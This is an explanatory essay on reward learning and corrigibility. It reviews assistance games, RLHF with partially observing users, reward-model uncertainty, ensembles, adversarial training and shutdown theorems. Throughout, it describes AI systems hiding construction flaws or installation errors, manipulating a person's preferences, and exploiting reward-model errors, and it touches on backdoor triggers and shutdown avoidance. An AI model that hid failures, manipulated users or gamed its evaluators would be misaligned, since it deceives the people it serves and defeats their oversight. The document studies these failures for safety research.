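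The robot assumes that the owner plays the game perfectly, so it expects her to reject a house with hidden flaws if she minds being manipulated. The lowest payoff it expects is therefore 0. Hiding the flaws once has an expected payoff of 5.5, compared with 8 for honest work, but her reaction would reveal whether she enjoys being manipulated. If she does, every later house is worth 3 more. With at least two more houses to build, the experiment seems worthwhile. The real owner can't see the flaws, so she approves the house. The robot becomes certain that she likes being manipulated and hides the flaws in every later house.

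Stuart Armstrong states the problem more generally in *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*. The robot can begin by manipulating the human, for example with a trick, a drug or effective propaganda. If it does, she will pursue one goal afterwards, and if it doesn't, she will pursue another. The robot could explain both outcomes by supposing that she has always had a single compound wish, to have the first goal if manipulated and the second if not. On that reading, the robot only learns what she wants and never changes it. In practice, the robot decides which goal she ends up with, and it has a reason to pick whichever is easier to satisfy.

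To avoid this, the robot would have to treat the manipulated behaviour as a kind of error. But Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that a person's behaviour alone isn't enough to tell her goals from her errors, so somebody has to tell the robot which is which. The problem wouldn't arise if the robot could already recognise all its manipulative actions.

A commenter replied that the standard assistance game may be unable to represent manipulation, because it doesn't include a human mind that the robot's actions can change. Armstrong considers this failing fundamental, but the commenter thought it minor, since a machine can hardly be expected to work out what a person wants if she can't work it out herself.

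Others in the debate doubted that a consistent Bayesian machine would manipulate anyone to learn a convenient answer. If it knows that its actions influence what a person says, it will discount what they say, and if it doesn't know, it has no reason to try. I find this fairly convincing about deliberate manipulation, but it doesn't apply to the house-builder, which fooled the owner unintentionally. It expected her to see through the trick, so it misread her approval when she didn't.

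### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

The owner approved a bad house because she couldn't see its flaws, and people who rate AI assistants are often in her position. For example, a chatbot may read a dozen web pages and show the user only a paragraph. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what RLHF learns from a person who sees only part of what happened. She forms a belief about the rest from what she sees, and compares options by their average value under that belief. Standard RLHF treats her answers as if she had seen everything, so with unlimited data it learns how good things look to her.

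In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and the user sees only a log. The assistant can try to install a package normally, try with error messages hidden, or skip it. Suppose, with invented values, that the installation works half the time, and that a success is worth 5, a visible failure −3, a hidden failure −4 and skipping 0. Trying normally is then worth 1 on average, and trying with error messages hidden 0.5.

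After a hidden failure, the log doesn't mention the package. If the user thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it skipped the package, she values what she sees at −0.4. The learned reward is therefore 2.3 for hiding errors and 1 for trying normally, so the assistant learns to hide its errors. More comparisons from the same user would only increase the reward model's confidence in the −0.4. Honest logging would get the higher reward only if she put the chance of a hidden failure above 75%.

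Suspicious users cause a different problem. If a user takes silence in the log to mean that the assistant skipped the work, the assistant learns to print long reports that she doesn't want to read. Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation and this one overjustification. They proved that RLHF's optimal policy must show at least one of these failures if what the human sees is fully determined by what happens, and if that policy is suboptimal under the true objective and the truly optimal policy is suboptimal under RLHF's objective. The result also applies to DPO. According to Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, two experiments in 2024 found that training on human feedback taught language models to mislead people.

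A learner can do better if it knows what the user sees and believes. In four small simulations, standard RLHF never found the best policy, but a version given the user's exact beliefs found it in three. If the user's comparisons contain enough information, small mistakes the learner makes about her beliefs cause only small errors in the result.

Sometimes a user's choices don't contain enough information to determine what she values. After a successful installation, the log looks the same whether or not error messages were switched off. If the user thinks the two equally likely, her choices reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success. An average of 5 could come from 5 and 5, or from −90 and 100. Even a learner that models her perfectly couldn't tell which from unlimited comparisons of this sort. The chipped china cup posed the same problem, and a model that keeps only one best-fitting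 reward would hide it. Lang and colleagues suggest that a machine might act conservatively in such cases.

### When the assistant decides what the person sees

An assistant that shares the human's goals may still hide things from her, but sometimes it reveals failures that the RLHF assistant would hide. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld et al., 2024) describes an assistant on a computer where logging is off. An installation works half the time, and the human then decides whether to run an experiment that is worth 1 if it worked and −2 if it didn't. Without a log, she shouldn't run the experiment, and gets 0. With a log, she can run it only when the installation worked, and gets 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging back on, which lets her see when the installation failed.

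But Emmons and colleagues also found three reasons for a well-meaning assistant to withhold information from a user. First, it may know something that it can't tell her. If it can see which versions of a program will work on her machine and she can't, it does best to remove the others from her list of options. Second, it may want to learn her tastes, and show her a false choice between two types of computer to find out which she prefers. Third, she makes mistakes. Suppose one of two settings is useless and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A noisily rational human with β = 1 gets 3.86 on average if she reads the full manual, and 3.93 if she reads a summary that says only which setting is better, because she is more likely to pick the useless setting when she knows the other is worth only 1.

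They tested the trade-off in a simulated game with five products, where the human knew one fact about each product and the assistant knew a different fact about some of them. The more information the assistant had that the human lacked, the greater the benefit of hiding products from her. When her choices were nearly random, the best policy was to hide all but one product, which amounts to choosing for her.

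None of this has to give her false beliefs. Emmons and colleagues proved that if she knows the assistant's policy, she can allow for what it hides and stay calibrated, though she will be less certain than if she had seen everything. They therefore call it interference rather than deception. A free channel for messages also removes the first two incentives, at least for players who can understand each other.

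Real users seldom know their assistant's policy. Suppose Ruth's robot hides the jams it thinks she won't like, and she picks strawberry from the two remaining. If the software that learns her tastes assumes she saw the whole shelf, it will infer that she prefers strawberry to every jam the robot hid. The shopper with the peanuts overlooked the cheaper pack by accident, but here the robot limits Ruth's options based on its guesses about her tastes, and her choices then seem to confirm those guesses.

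## When training itself exploits errors in confidence

The robot that hid jams from Ruth ended up with evidence for its own guesses, though nobody had set out to mislead it. Training can also exploit a reward model's errors without anyone intending it. When developers use RLHF to train a language model, called the policy, high-scoring answers become more common whether the score reflects real quality or a mistake by the reward model. This can happen even if the policy doesn't have any concept of the reward model. Almost all the evidence on this comes from reward models for language models, and none of it comes from assistance games.

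Developers usually subtract a penalty when the policy moves away from the model they started with. If τ is the weight of that penalty, the policy that does best overall gives answer y with probability

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/τ)

where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving y, and r(y) is its score. Suppose the starting model gives a certain bad answer once in 1,000 tries, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 8 points above all the others, which tie. With τ = 1, the best policy gives the bad answer about 75% of the time. With τ = 2, it does so about 5% of the time, but the stronger penalty would hold back a real improvement just as much.

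A developer who checked the reward model on 100 answers from the starting model would have about a 90% chance of not seeing the bad answer. The reward model could pass that check and still misjudge three-quarters of the answers it scores at the end of training, because training itself causes a distribution shift. An attacker who found one misjudged cup could profit by presenting it repeatedly, and training exploits a misjudged answer in much the same way.

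Overoptimisation, also called reward hacking, means pushing a learned reward so high that true quality falls. Hahami and colleagues recount that Gao and colleagues showed this in 2023 by using a stronger "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. As training went on, the policy's scores on the ordinary and gold reward models diverged. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report a more recent example in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, where the policy's win rate against other answers peaked after about 600 training steps and then declined, and the policy became excessively cautious about safety.

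### The argument from vulnerable helpers

FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that most plans for making a powerful AI system safe rely on helper systems, such as reward models, to train or check it. FAR.AI knew of no machine-learning system with a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. If training rewards the main system for whatever its helper approves, it also optimises for finding the helper's weaknesses. Gradient descent, the routine procedure that adjusts a network's parameters a little at a time, may be enough to find them.

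The essay rates the risk of several plans by how able the main system would be to exploit its helper and how much incentive it would have to do so. It rates training on a learned reward, whether through RLHF or inverse reinforcement learning, as high risk because the incentive is high. It rates imitating human demonstrations lower because a system that only copies gains little by fooling its helper, but this method tends to stop at about human ability. It also gives a lower rating to using a tool only to inspect the finished system, though the risk rises if developers use the tool's results to decide which training runs to abandon. FAR.AI presents these ratings as subjective.

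An experiment with the board game Go gives reason to doubt that more capable helpers are harder to fool. Researchers at FAR.AI trained an opponent for the Go program KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo itself. The opponent won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that plays better than any human. Go programs should be unusually hard to attack, because they are built to withstand opponents.

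The argument is somewhat weaker if people keep labelling the policy's new answers. When the policy finds an error, annotators mark the answer down and the reward model learns from the correction, which is a kind of adversarial training. FAR.AI agrees that this helps but warns that the policy might find errors faster than people can correct them, or learn to fool the people too. Deliberate adversarial training has made attacks harder but hasn't stopped them, and it isn't obvious why an accidental version would do better.

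Errors may then only increase the number of labels needed for learning, as a defender could argue, but the size of that increase matters. If nearly every new answer needed a human label, the reward model would save no work, and developers could train the policy on the human judgements directly.

Another reply is that a reward model doesn't have to score strange answers correctly if it can detect them and assign low confidence to its scores. This is easier, though the attacks on classifiers suggest it is still hard. Relying on this also makes the safety of the whole system depend on the reward model's confidence estimates.

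### How good the estimates are before training starts

Each of the methods that *RewardUQ* compares gives an answer a score r and an uncertainty u, which together make an interval:

r ± k·u

For an ensemble, u is the standard deviation of its members' scores. The members can be separate models or small networks on top of one language model. For dropout, u is the standard deviation of the scores from repeated runs of one model. A Bayesian linear head has a posterior over the weights that turn the language model's internal features into a score. Its u is large for features that varied little in the training comparisons. The designers choose k, which *RewardUQ* set to 2 for some methods and 0.5 for the Bayesian head.

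Details of these methods affect what u measures. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so one member of an ensemble might score two answers 3 and 2 while another scores them 13 and 12. Both members give the same difference, but the standard deviation of their scores for each answer is about 7. *RewardUQ* prevents this with a training term that keeps every member's scores centred on zero.

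The Bayesian head has a different weakness. To save computation, *RewardUQ* used a version whose u depends on which answers people compared but not on which they preferred. Fifty forged comparisons about medicines would therefore shrink u as much as fifty honest ones.

*RewardUQ* trained its reward models on three datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested them on the original RewardBench. Some of the models started from general-purpose language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and others from models of up to 8 billion parameters already trained to judge answers on about 26 million comparisons. A prediction counted as confident if the intervals for the two answers didn't overlap. Methods gained credit for confident predictions that were right and lost credit for those that were wrong.

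The Bayesian head performed best in most settings, but did worse than an ensemble of small networks after training on the smallest dataset. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that left the language model unchanged did much better when it had already learned to judge answers, and *RewardUQ* suggests that most earlier work would have benefited from starting with such a model.

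Calibration looked reasonable, with expected calibration errors mostly below 0.10. The error for the ends of the intervals was mostly below 0.04, but that measure only penalises intervals that are too narrow, so a model could score perfectly by making every interval very wide. The researchers had also chosen their settings partly for low calibration error on a validation set.

Larger reward models improved less than expected on the combined score, which *RewardUQ* attributes to greater overconfidence. However, its calibration plots show that the smaller models' predictions were mostly near 50% and slightly overconfident when further from it. These results use different measures, the first based on overlapping intervals and the second on predicted probabilities, so they don't establish whether larger reward models are generally more or less overconfident.

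*RewardUQ* ran no reinforcement learning, to study the estimates by themselves. An average over a fixed test set reveals little about the one answer in 1,000 that training would find. Sun and colleagues came closer to that problem by testing reward models on unfamiliar text: mathematics, law, Chinese and Japanese. An ensemble of five models was about as uncertain on this material as on ordinary chat, so disagreement among the models did not help identify unfamiliar text. Sun and colleagues' own model was more uncertain on the unfamiliar text. It learns a mean and a standard deviation for each answer's score, and measures uncertainty by how much the resulting range of scores overlaps with the ranges for other answers.

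They also reversed a growing share of the training labels. Their model's uncertainty rose until half the labels were reversed, then fell as the reversed labels became the majority. A measure of noise should behave this way, but the model ends up confident in the opposite of what people wanted. *RewardUQ* classifies models of this type as measuring aleatoric uncertainty. If that is right, there is little theoretical reason to expect them to recognise unfamiliar answers, and the case for relying on them to do so rests on experiments like this one.

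### Pessimism

A developer who has an uncertainty estimate can train the policy on

r − λu

instead of r, where λ sets how heavily uncertainty counts against an answer. With an ensemble, the developer can also use the lowest score that any member gives. Both are forms of pessimism, and they apply the idea behind risk-averse planning to every answer that the policy tries during training.

In 2023, Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine an ensemble's scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The last two rules, which are pessimistic, reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions that year, but found that ensembles reduce the problem without eliminating it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) describes their result as showing that ensembles helped more when their members already differed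 before developers fine-tuned them as reward models, though every member still gave high scores to some failures.

Hahami and colleagues later showed that all three rules are versions of one formula. They treat an answer's reward as a probability distribution and imagine an adversary who can replace it with a worse one, but pays more the further he moves from the original. The score that survives is

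r̃ = −τ ln E[exp(−r/τ)]

For simplicity, τ is the same as in the penalty on the policy. When τ is very large, the adversary can change almost nothing and r̃ approaches the mean. When τ is close to 0, the adversary is almost unconstrained and r̃ approaches the minimum. If the distribution is normal, with mean μ and variance σ², then r̃ = μ − σ²/(2τ), which is the variance rule with a multiplier of 1/(2τ).

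Suppose eight of ten models score an answer at 5 and the other two score it at −1, for a mean of 3.8. With τ = 5, the full formula gives 3.1 and the normal version gives 3.2. With τ = 0.5, the full formula gives −0.2 and the normal version gives −2.6, which is lower than any model's score. The normal version therefore over-penalises answers when the models' scores form separate clusters. The variance estimate is also unreliable in small ensembles, and with five members it is typically off by about 71%.

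The same paper also derives the opposite rule. If training is treated as Bayesian inference about which answers are best, averaging over the uncertain reward gives μ + σ²/(2τ), so uncertainty raises an answer's score. Each derivation is valid under its own assumptions, so designers have to choose caution deliberately, as with Ruth's painted bowl. The paper contains no experiments and warns that the penalty is useful only if σ² tracks real epistemic uncertainty.

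### Errors that every model shares

Suppose Ruth has compared many pairs of photographs of her kitchen, and the robot has trained three reward models on her answers. It now considers three ways to leave the room:

| Kitchen | Scores from the three models | True value to Ruth | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidied properly | 5, 6, 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Polished until the glare fools one model | 15, 3, 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 0.1 |
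| Clutter hidden in the oven | 8.9, 9, 9.1 | −5 | 9 | 8.9 | 8.9 |

With only the first two options, the mean would pick the glare, and either pessimistic rule would correct that mistake. But with the oven included, all three rules pick the oven. Pessimism increases its lead over the properly tidied kitchen from 3 points to 3.9, because it favors options on which the models agree. The photographs never showed the inside of the oven, so all three models learned from the same uninformative comparisons. A fourth model trained on those comparisons would probably agree with the other three.

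Afrin and Shihab analyse this problem for learned judges, a term that covers reward models and language models that grade answers. Suppose J judges are equally reliable. The error of each has variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ. Then

variance of the mean's error = σ²(1 + (J − 1)ρ)/J

average disagreement = σ²(J − 1)(1 − ρ)/J

The judges' disagreement and the error that survives averaging add up to σ², so for judges of a given quality, lower disagreement means more surviving error. A developer can measure the disagreement but can't find σ² from the scores alone.

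Afrin and Shihab proved this last point with a simple substitution. If an answer's true quality is raised by any amount and every judge's error is lowered by the same amount, all the scores stay the same. Scores near 9 for the kitchen with the full oven would fit equally well if it is worth 9 to Ruth and the models are right, or if it is worth −5 and all three are wrong by about 14. Someone has to open the oven to find out which is true.

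In one audit, four judges were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. If the judges' errors were equally large, the average correlation between those errors was about 0.56, and even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth no more than 1.8 independent ones.

The paper also bounds how far a search can exploit the error that remains. If a system picks the highest-scoring of K candidate answers, the ensemble overrates the winner by at most

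√(2v ln K)

on average, apart from any constant error that affects all the candidates equally. Here v limits how widely the mean's error can spread. With v = 1, the bound is 1.7 for 4 candidates, 3.7 for 1,000 and 5.3 for a million, so more searching makes things worse only slowly. However, the proof requires extreme errors to be rare, and to stay rare as the search adapts to earlier scores. Training a policy can break that condition, because it changes where the answers come from.

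Another test used maths word problems, where researchers can check the answers. A small language model wrote 32 candidate answers to each problem, and a panel of five judges chose one. Across 120 test problems, choosing by the panel's mean score gave a correct answer 12 times, the minimum and the uncertainty penalty 13 times each, and the best single judge 9 times. A perfect judge would have chosen correctly 44 times. None of the differences from the mean was statistically clear. The two pessimistic rules, the minimum and the uncertainty penalty, are meant to reduce overrating, but they overrated their chosen answers by more than the mean did. Five judges did slightly better than one on average, but the small model solved so few problems that this is a narrow test.

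A difference between the experiments may explain why these results seem to conflict with the earlier finding that pessimism reduces reward hacking. Coste and colleagues trained a policy against the ensemble, which can lead the policy to answers that fool one member badly, like the glare in Ruth's kitchen. Choosing among 32 ordinary candidates applies much less optimization pressure, so there may have been fewer such errors for disagreement to reveal.

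Measuring shared error requires a trustworthy reference, and researchers often use another learned judge. Random noise in that judge is indistinguishable from an error that all the others share. Researchers can cancel out the noise by using two references whose errors are unrelated, but Afrin and Shihab found that two candidates had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. They also tried to compute a guaranteed limit on the error for the maths problems, but their 80 pairs of answers gave a limit too loose to exclude anything. They estimate that a useful limit would take about 100,000 pairs.

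### Searching for errors in advance

Developers can also look for a reward model's errors before the policy finds them. Adv-RM, the method in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, rewards a language model for answers that two reward models dispute. An answer earns

R₁(y) − λR₂(y)

if its score on the target model, R₁, is above average for the prompt. R₂ is the second model's score, and λ is between 8 and 12, so the search mostly looks for answers that the second model considers terrible. The researchers then keep only the answers with unusually high disagreement.

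Attacks on three leading reward models, with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters, produced high-scoring answers that human judges agreed were worse than an ordinary answer in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases respectively. Training a policy for much longer than usual produced such answers only 18% to 24% of the time. One model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation.

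The researchers added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data as rejected examples, retrained the reward model and searched again. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. A policy trained on the retrained reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as one trained on an ordinary reward model, but its best performance was only slightly higher. The retrained reward model scored 84.0 on RewardBench, against 83.3 for the ordinary one, so a developer who relied on that test would barely have noticed the change. The process took three times as much computing as standard RLHF.

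The same work tested how well disagreement between two reward models predicts quality. The correlation between disagreement and the gold score was −0.05 for ordinary answers, which made disagreement almost useless as a predictor, but −0.70 for answers from the adversarial search. A penalty on disagreement therefore mostly adds noise early in training, when answers are still ordinary, and becomes useful once the policy produces unusual ones. This helps explain why ensembles can look good in one experiment and poor in another.

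Adv-RM would never find the clutter in Ruth's oven, because all her models give that kitchen a high score. When the search stops finding errors, the developer learns that few errors remain on which the models disagree, but learns nothing about the errors they share. The paper also reports that answers one model wrongly scored highly rarely got high scores from another. The search would produce that pattern even if shared errors were common, since it selects answers that at least one other model scores low.

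One result does hint at shared errors. For the 70-billion-parameter model, people confirmed 83% of the attacks, but a large language model acting as judge confirmed only 24%. The researchers suggest that such judges may also be fooled by adversarial answers. REFORM, another method from 2025, uses the reward model to guide a search for answers that the model scores wrongly, then adds those answers to the model's training data.

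### Using uncertainty during training

Some newer methods change how strongly each score influences the policy. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* does this for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training method. GRPO collects several answers to a prompt, compares each score with the group's average, and reinforces the answers above it. One wildly overrated answer can therefore raise the average so much that good answers fall below it. In the paper's example, a user asks for a brief tip, and the four answers have an average score of 9. A concise, helpful answer scores 8 and a padded one scores 20. After GRPO divides each score's difference from the average by the standard deviation, the helpful answer gets −0.15 and the padded one gets +1.66, so training discourages the better answer.

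The proposed reward model predicts a range of possible rewards for each answer and uses the median as its score. Conformal prediction then adjusts the range so that it contains the true reward about 90% of the time. Answers with wide ranges have less influence on training:

A = s²/(s² + n²) × (r − m)/s

Here m is the group's average score, s² is the estimated variance of true quality within the group, and n² is the noise variance of this answer's score, derived from the width of its range. A Bayesian would use the same weight, s²/(s² + n²), to pull a noisy measurement towards the average. This rule reduces the influence of uncertain answers on training, whether their scores are high or low, whereas r − λu discourages them.

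The correction may not be enough, even in the paper's own example. If n² is 91 for the padded answer and 1 for each of the others, the padded answer's value falls from 1.66 to about 0.45. But the helpful answer's value also falls, from −0.15 to about −0.21, because the padded answer's score still counts in full towards the group's average. Training would still favour the padded answer, though more slowly.

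In tests on three datasets, this reward model predicted scores more accurately than the alternatives on the half of cases where its uncertainty was lowest. On the dataset with the clearest gain, it cut the mean squared error for those cases from 0.042 to 0.013. The abstract also reports less reward hacking, but all the paper's experiments test the reward model on fixed data, without training a policy. According to the paper, a severe shift during training could make the ranges unreliable, so the 90% guarantee is weakest under such a shift, when a developer would most want it.

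Sun and colleagues did train policies, subtracting their overlap measure from the reward as in r − λu. Their policy improved for longer and reached a higher peak win rate than policies trained with a standard reward model or an ensemble. The penalty delayed the decline in quality but did not prevent it, and Eisenstein and colleagues had described the same effect for ensembles.

### Whether staying close to the start is safe

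A developer can also try to prevent overoptimisation by keeping the policy close to its starting model. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (*Pessimism's Paradox*, 2026) argue that this can backfire. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter language model on fixed comparisons with DPO, using three strengths of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. They then trained each version further on maths problems, with three small reward models supplying the score, and measured how far the score exceeded the share of correct answers.

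Their measure of total damage rose from 31.1 at the weakest penalty to 43.0 at the middle one and 145.8 at the strongest. They conclude that cautious early training narrows the range of answers a policy gives, which makes the reward models' errors easier to exploit later.

The evidence for this is weak. Three settings would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. The damage measure adds up only the moments when the score had grown more than accuracy, relative to where each began, and for most of the training accuracy had grown more. At one point, the gap for the weakest penalty reached about −3 million, which makes sense only if the researchers divided by a starting value close to zero. The penalty setting also affected the second phase of training, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of caution in the first phase.

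The explanation also has problems. The paper states that a stronger penalty reduces the variety of a policy's answers, but its proof implies that variety increases or stays the same, and the measured variety was nearly identical in all three versions. The most cautious version's answers were also closer to the reward models' training data, although the explanation implies they should be further away. Disagreement among the reward models did rise with the penalty, from 1.80 to 2.09, which would be worth testing with more settings and repeated runs.

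The second phase trained each policy on the mean of the three reward models' scores, regardless of how much the models disagreed, so the experiment doesn't test pessimism about rewards, despite its title. To find out whether r − λu would have prevented the damage, a developer would have to rerun the experiment with the penalty included.

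## Guarantees that hold when confidence is wrong

A safety guarantee applies only when its assumptions are true. The off-switch theorems guarantee that a robot will ask Ruth before it acts if its belief is right and she is rational. An attacker can make an assumption false, for instance by shrinking the robot's uncertainty or by answering in Ruth's place, and so can a mistake by the designers.

Several designs depend less on the machine's confidence being right. Each depends instead on something else, which an attacker or an error would have to break for the design to fail. The evidence consists of proofs and small worked examples about idealised agents, and includes no tests of working systems under attack.

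### When a machine shuts down properly

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give three conditions that together ensure a person does not lose, on average, by having an agent around. The agent must be obedient, meaning that when she orders a shutdown, it shuts down itself and any other machines it has set running. She must be vigilant, meaning that she orders a shutdown whenever, given what she can see, letting the agent continue would be worse for her than stopping it. The agent must also be cautious, meaning that shutting it down would not, on average, leave her below a neutral level of utility.

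Caution rules out a robot that obeys shutdown commands but makes it harmful to give one. If Ruth's robot moved her medicines to a cupboard that only it could open, she might sensibly never switch it off, even though it would obey if she tried.

When continuing would be worse than shutdown, Ruth orders the robot to stop, and it does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. This proves that, on average, she does at least as well as she would by always shutting the robot down. Under the caution condition, always shutting it down has an average value of at least zero, so her average outcome is also at least zero.

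This argument doesn't depend on the robot's confidence. The robot could be badly wrong about what Ruth wants, as long as she stops it in time. But this demands a lot of Ruth. Suppose half the robot's plans are worth 4 to her, half are worth −10, and shutdown is worth 0. If she stops every bad plan, she gains 2 per plan on average. If she misses more than 40% of the bad ones, she would be better off without the robot. Because the theorem allows for stakes of any size, it requires her to stop every bad plan.

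An agent in an assistance game takes a different route. It maximises her utility according to its own beliefs, and shuts down only if it concludes that this is better for her. Carey and Everitt proved that such an agent shuts down whenever it should if four conditions hold:

1. It knows her preferences with certainty from what it has observed.
2. Its decision to shut down really does shut it down.
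3. She never orders a shutdown when continuing would be better.
4. It knows everything she could see when she decided.

Certainty about her preferences is a demanding condition, and every attack on inputs or feedback threatens it. A forged order or an ordinary mistake violates the condition on her requests. The last condition fails if she has noticed something that the robot's camera missed. Carey and Everitt accept that these conditions hold only in restricted circumstances.

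They also show how a wrong model of the person can do harm. In their example, a person wants one of three things, and an agent can manipulate her in a way that may change which one she asks for. If the agent has the right model of how manipulation changes her answers, it can manipulate her, correct for the change and score more than 2/3 on average. If it has the wrong model, it scores −2/3, worse than the 0 it would get by shutting down. An agent that did as she asked without manipulating her would score 2/3 under either model.

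A useful test of whether a human controls an agent is what would happen if her values changed. Carey and Everitt proved that an agent obeys her and keeps her vigilant if and only if it leaves her at least as well off as shutdown would, even if her values change in ways that don't make her less vigilant. An agent that has worked out what she wants but disobeys her can pass every test under her present values, though it would fail if she came to want obedience.

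Two older methods don't require the agent to have any beliefs about her preferences. Utility indifference gives the agent a compensating reward if she orders it to shut down, so that it gains nothing by seeking or avoiding the order. Causal indifference has the agent prepare for a shutdown order while planning as if its actions could not affect whether she gives one. In another of the paper's examples, agents using either method still manipulate her, because manipulation raises their ordinary reward. As a result, she sometimes fails to order a shutdown that she needs, and her average utility is −1/4.

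Carey and Everitt propose directly constraining an agent to obey, to keep the person vigilant and to be cautious. But vigilance and caution both depend on what the person really values, so an agent that could check them exactly would already have her utility function and little need for her orders. Partial substitutes include having AI advisers debate a plan in front of her and penalising effects that are hard to reverse.

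### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* builds some of these substitutes into the goals of a corrigible agent, meaning one that accepts correction. The agent adds up five separate scores, with weights so unequal that no gain on the task can make up for a safety violation. The weights below are invented and assume that the task is worth between −1 and +1. The last column gives the 2025 version's suggestions for measuring each score in a language model.

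| Value | Score | Weight | Suggested measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting or shutting down without it | 14 | Probability of the token that stops the output |
| Access to the off switch | 0 if the switch is as likely to work as before, down to −1 | 7 | Effect of the action on whether shutdown is reachable |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, otherwise −1 | 6 | Accuracy against retrieved facts |
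| Low impact | 0 if other goals are as achievable as if the agent had done nothing, down to −1 | 5 | Distance between internal states |
| The task | −1 to +1 | 1 | Ordinary RLHF reward |

If the robot acts without approval, it loses 28 points on deference. All the other scores together could bring it at most 26. It therefore waits even if it is completely certain that its plan is good. The general condition for this is

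α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

where α₁ to α₅ are the weights in order and B is the most that the task can be worth. Two similar conditions put truthfulness and low impact above the task. Nayebi proved that under these conditions every optimal policy in a one-round game waits for approval, leaves the switch working, sends only true messages and avoids any impact penalty. Only then does it do the task as well as it can.

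The guarantee holds no matter how much the human and the agent each know or how irrational the human is, so it covers both the case of the legacy and modern code and the confident robot that skipped asking a noisy Ruth. Nayebi's robot would ask her, which lowers its average if its confidence was right and raises it if its confidence was far too high.

Nayebi proved that a corrigible agent can be harmful and that a beneficial one can be incorrigible. The robot described here would wait for approval even if the person giving it were a toddler, and the proof that it benefits people on average has to assume vigilance and caution. Vigilance is also harder to sustain when the robot needs approval for every action. One fake text message could be enough to make this robot give away her box of papers, unless its impact score covered them, whereas the robot that weighed the evidence needed two.

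If the other goals that the low-impact score protects include keeping the eggs whole, the robot will never make Ruth an omelette, however hungry she is. *Core Safety Values* suggests ignoring impacts below a threshold, but somebody has to choose the threshold and the list of goals.

### What the ranked values still have to learn

Nobody can write down exact formulas for truthfulness or impact in a real kitchen, so a machine would have to learn the scores. Nayebi bounds the probability that the one-round agent acts without approval, lies or has an impact it shouldn't:

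P(failure) ≤ (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (e + 4m)

Each Δ is a safety margin that depends on the weights, e is how far the agent's plan falls short of the best one, and m is the largest error in its total score. If the smallest nonzero impact penalty is 0.5, the weights in the table give margins of 9, 5 and 0.5. With these margins, and with e and m both equal to 0.01, the bound is about 12%.

The theorem needs a limit on the largest error across all possible histories, but the paper's abstract describes the scores as learned to a given mean-squared error. A score could be nearly perfect on average and still be very wrong on one strange input. Attackers look for such inputs, and training tends to find them. Separate scores prevent a correctly measured task reward from outweighing deference, but a doctored input can still make the truthfulness score wrong.

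The theorem for many rounds is much weaker. It requires every safety margin to be larger than 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by B. The discount factor γ is how much a reward in the next round counts compared with one now. The margin for low impact can't exceed α₄, and M is more than four times α₄ because the three weights above it are larger, so γ must be below 1/9. A reward three rounds away then counts for less than 1/729 of one now, so the theorem covers only agents that barely look ahead. The bound on failure also grows more than ninefold with each extra round. The condition for benefiting people over many rounds is stricter still. It requires every safe action to be as valuable as any action can be, and the agent to make no errors.

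An attacker might also replace the scores themselves. Nayebi proved that no program can decide, for every hacked agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever misbehave. The proof uses an agent that does something catastrophic if and only if some other program finishes running, so predicting its behaviour would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Nayebi argues that checking a limited number of steps is feasible. A check that samples some of the agent's possible runs could still miss a violation that only a rare trigger sets off, as in language models with backdoors.

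The 2025 version called the framework implementable and described the remaining work as ordinary machine learning. It noted that the suggested tests of honesty and impact worked for chats of about 4,000 tokens but would need richer data for agents that use tools for hours. The 2026 version says the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models, which seems fairer.

### Pessimism with a mentor

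A robot that always asks for help is tiresome to use. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that asks its mentor for help less and less over time but stays cautious about anything new. The mentor, which may be a human or a policy that people already trust, can choose an action on the agent's behalf.

The agent keeps a probability for each of many world-models, which predict what it will observe and what reward it will get. It takes the most probable models until they cover more than a share β of its belief, and follows the policy with the best worst case among them:

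π = argmax over policies of min V(policy, model), over the models in that set

Here V is the expected discounted reward, and β measures pessimism, not the noise in a person's choices. To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent samples one world-model and one model of the mentor according to their probabilities, then calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. It asks when this result exceeds its own worst case by more than a random margin. For example, if the agent's worst case is 0.3, the sampled mentor would get 0.8, and the margin is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent asks with probability 25%. It also always asks when its worst case is 0.

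Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that its probability of asking approaches zero. They also proved that designers can choose a broad class of events in advance, without having to know which event in it to worry about, and limit the risk that the agent causes one for the first time. For any event in the class, designers can set up the models and β so that, with probability as high as they like, the agent never causes the event unless the mentor has already done so.

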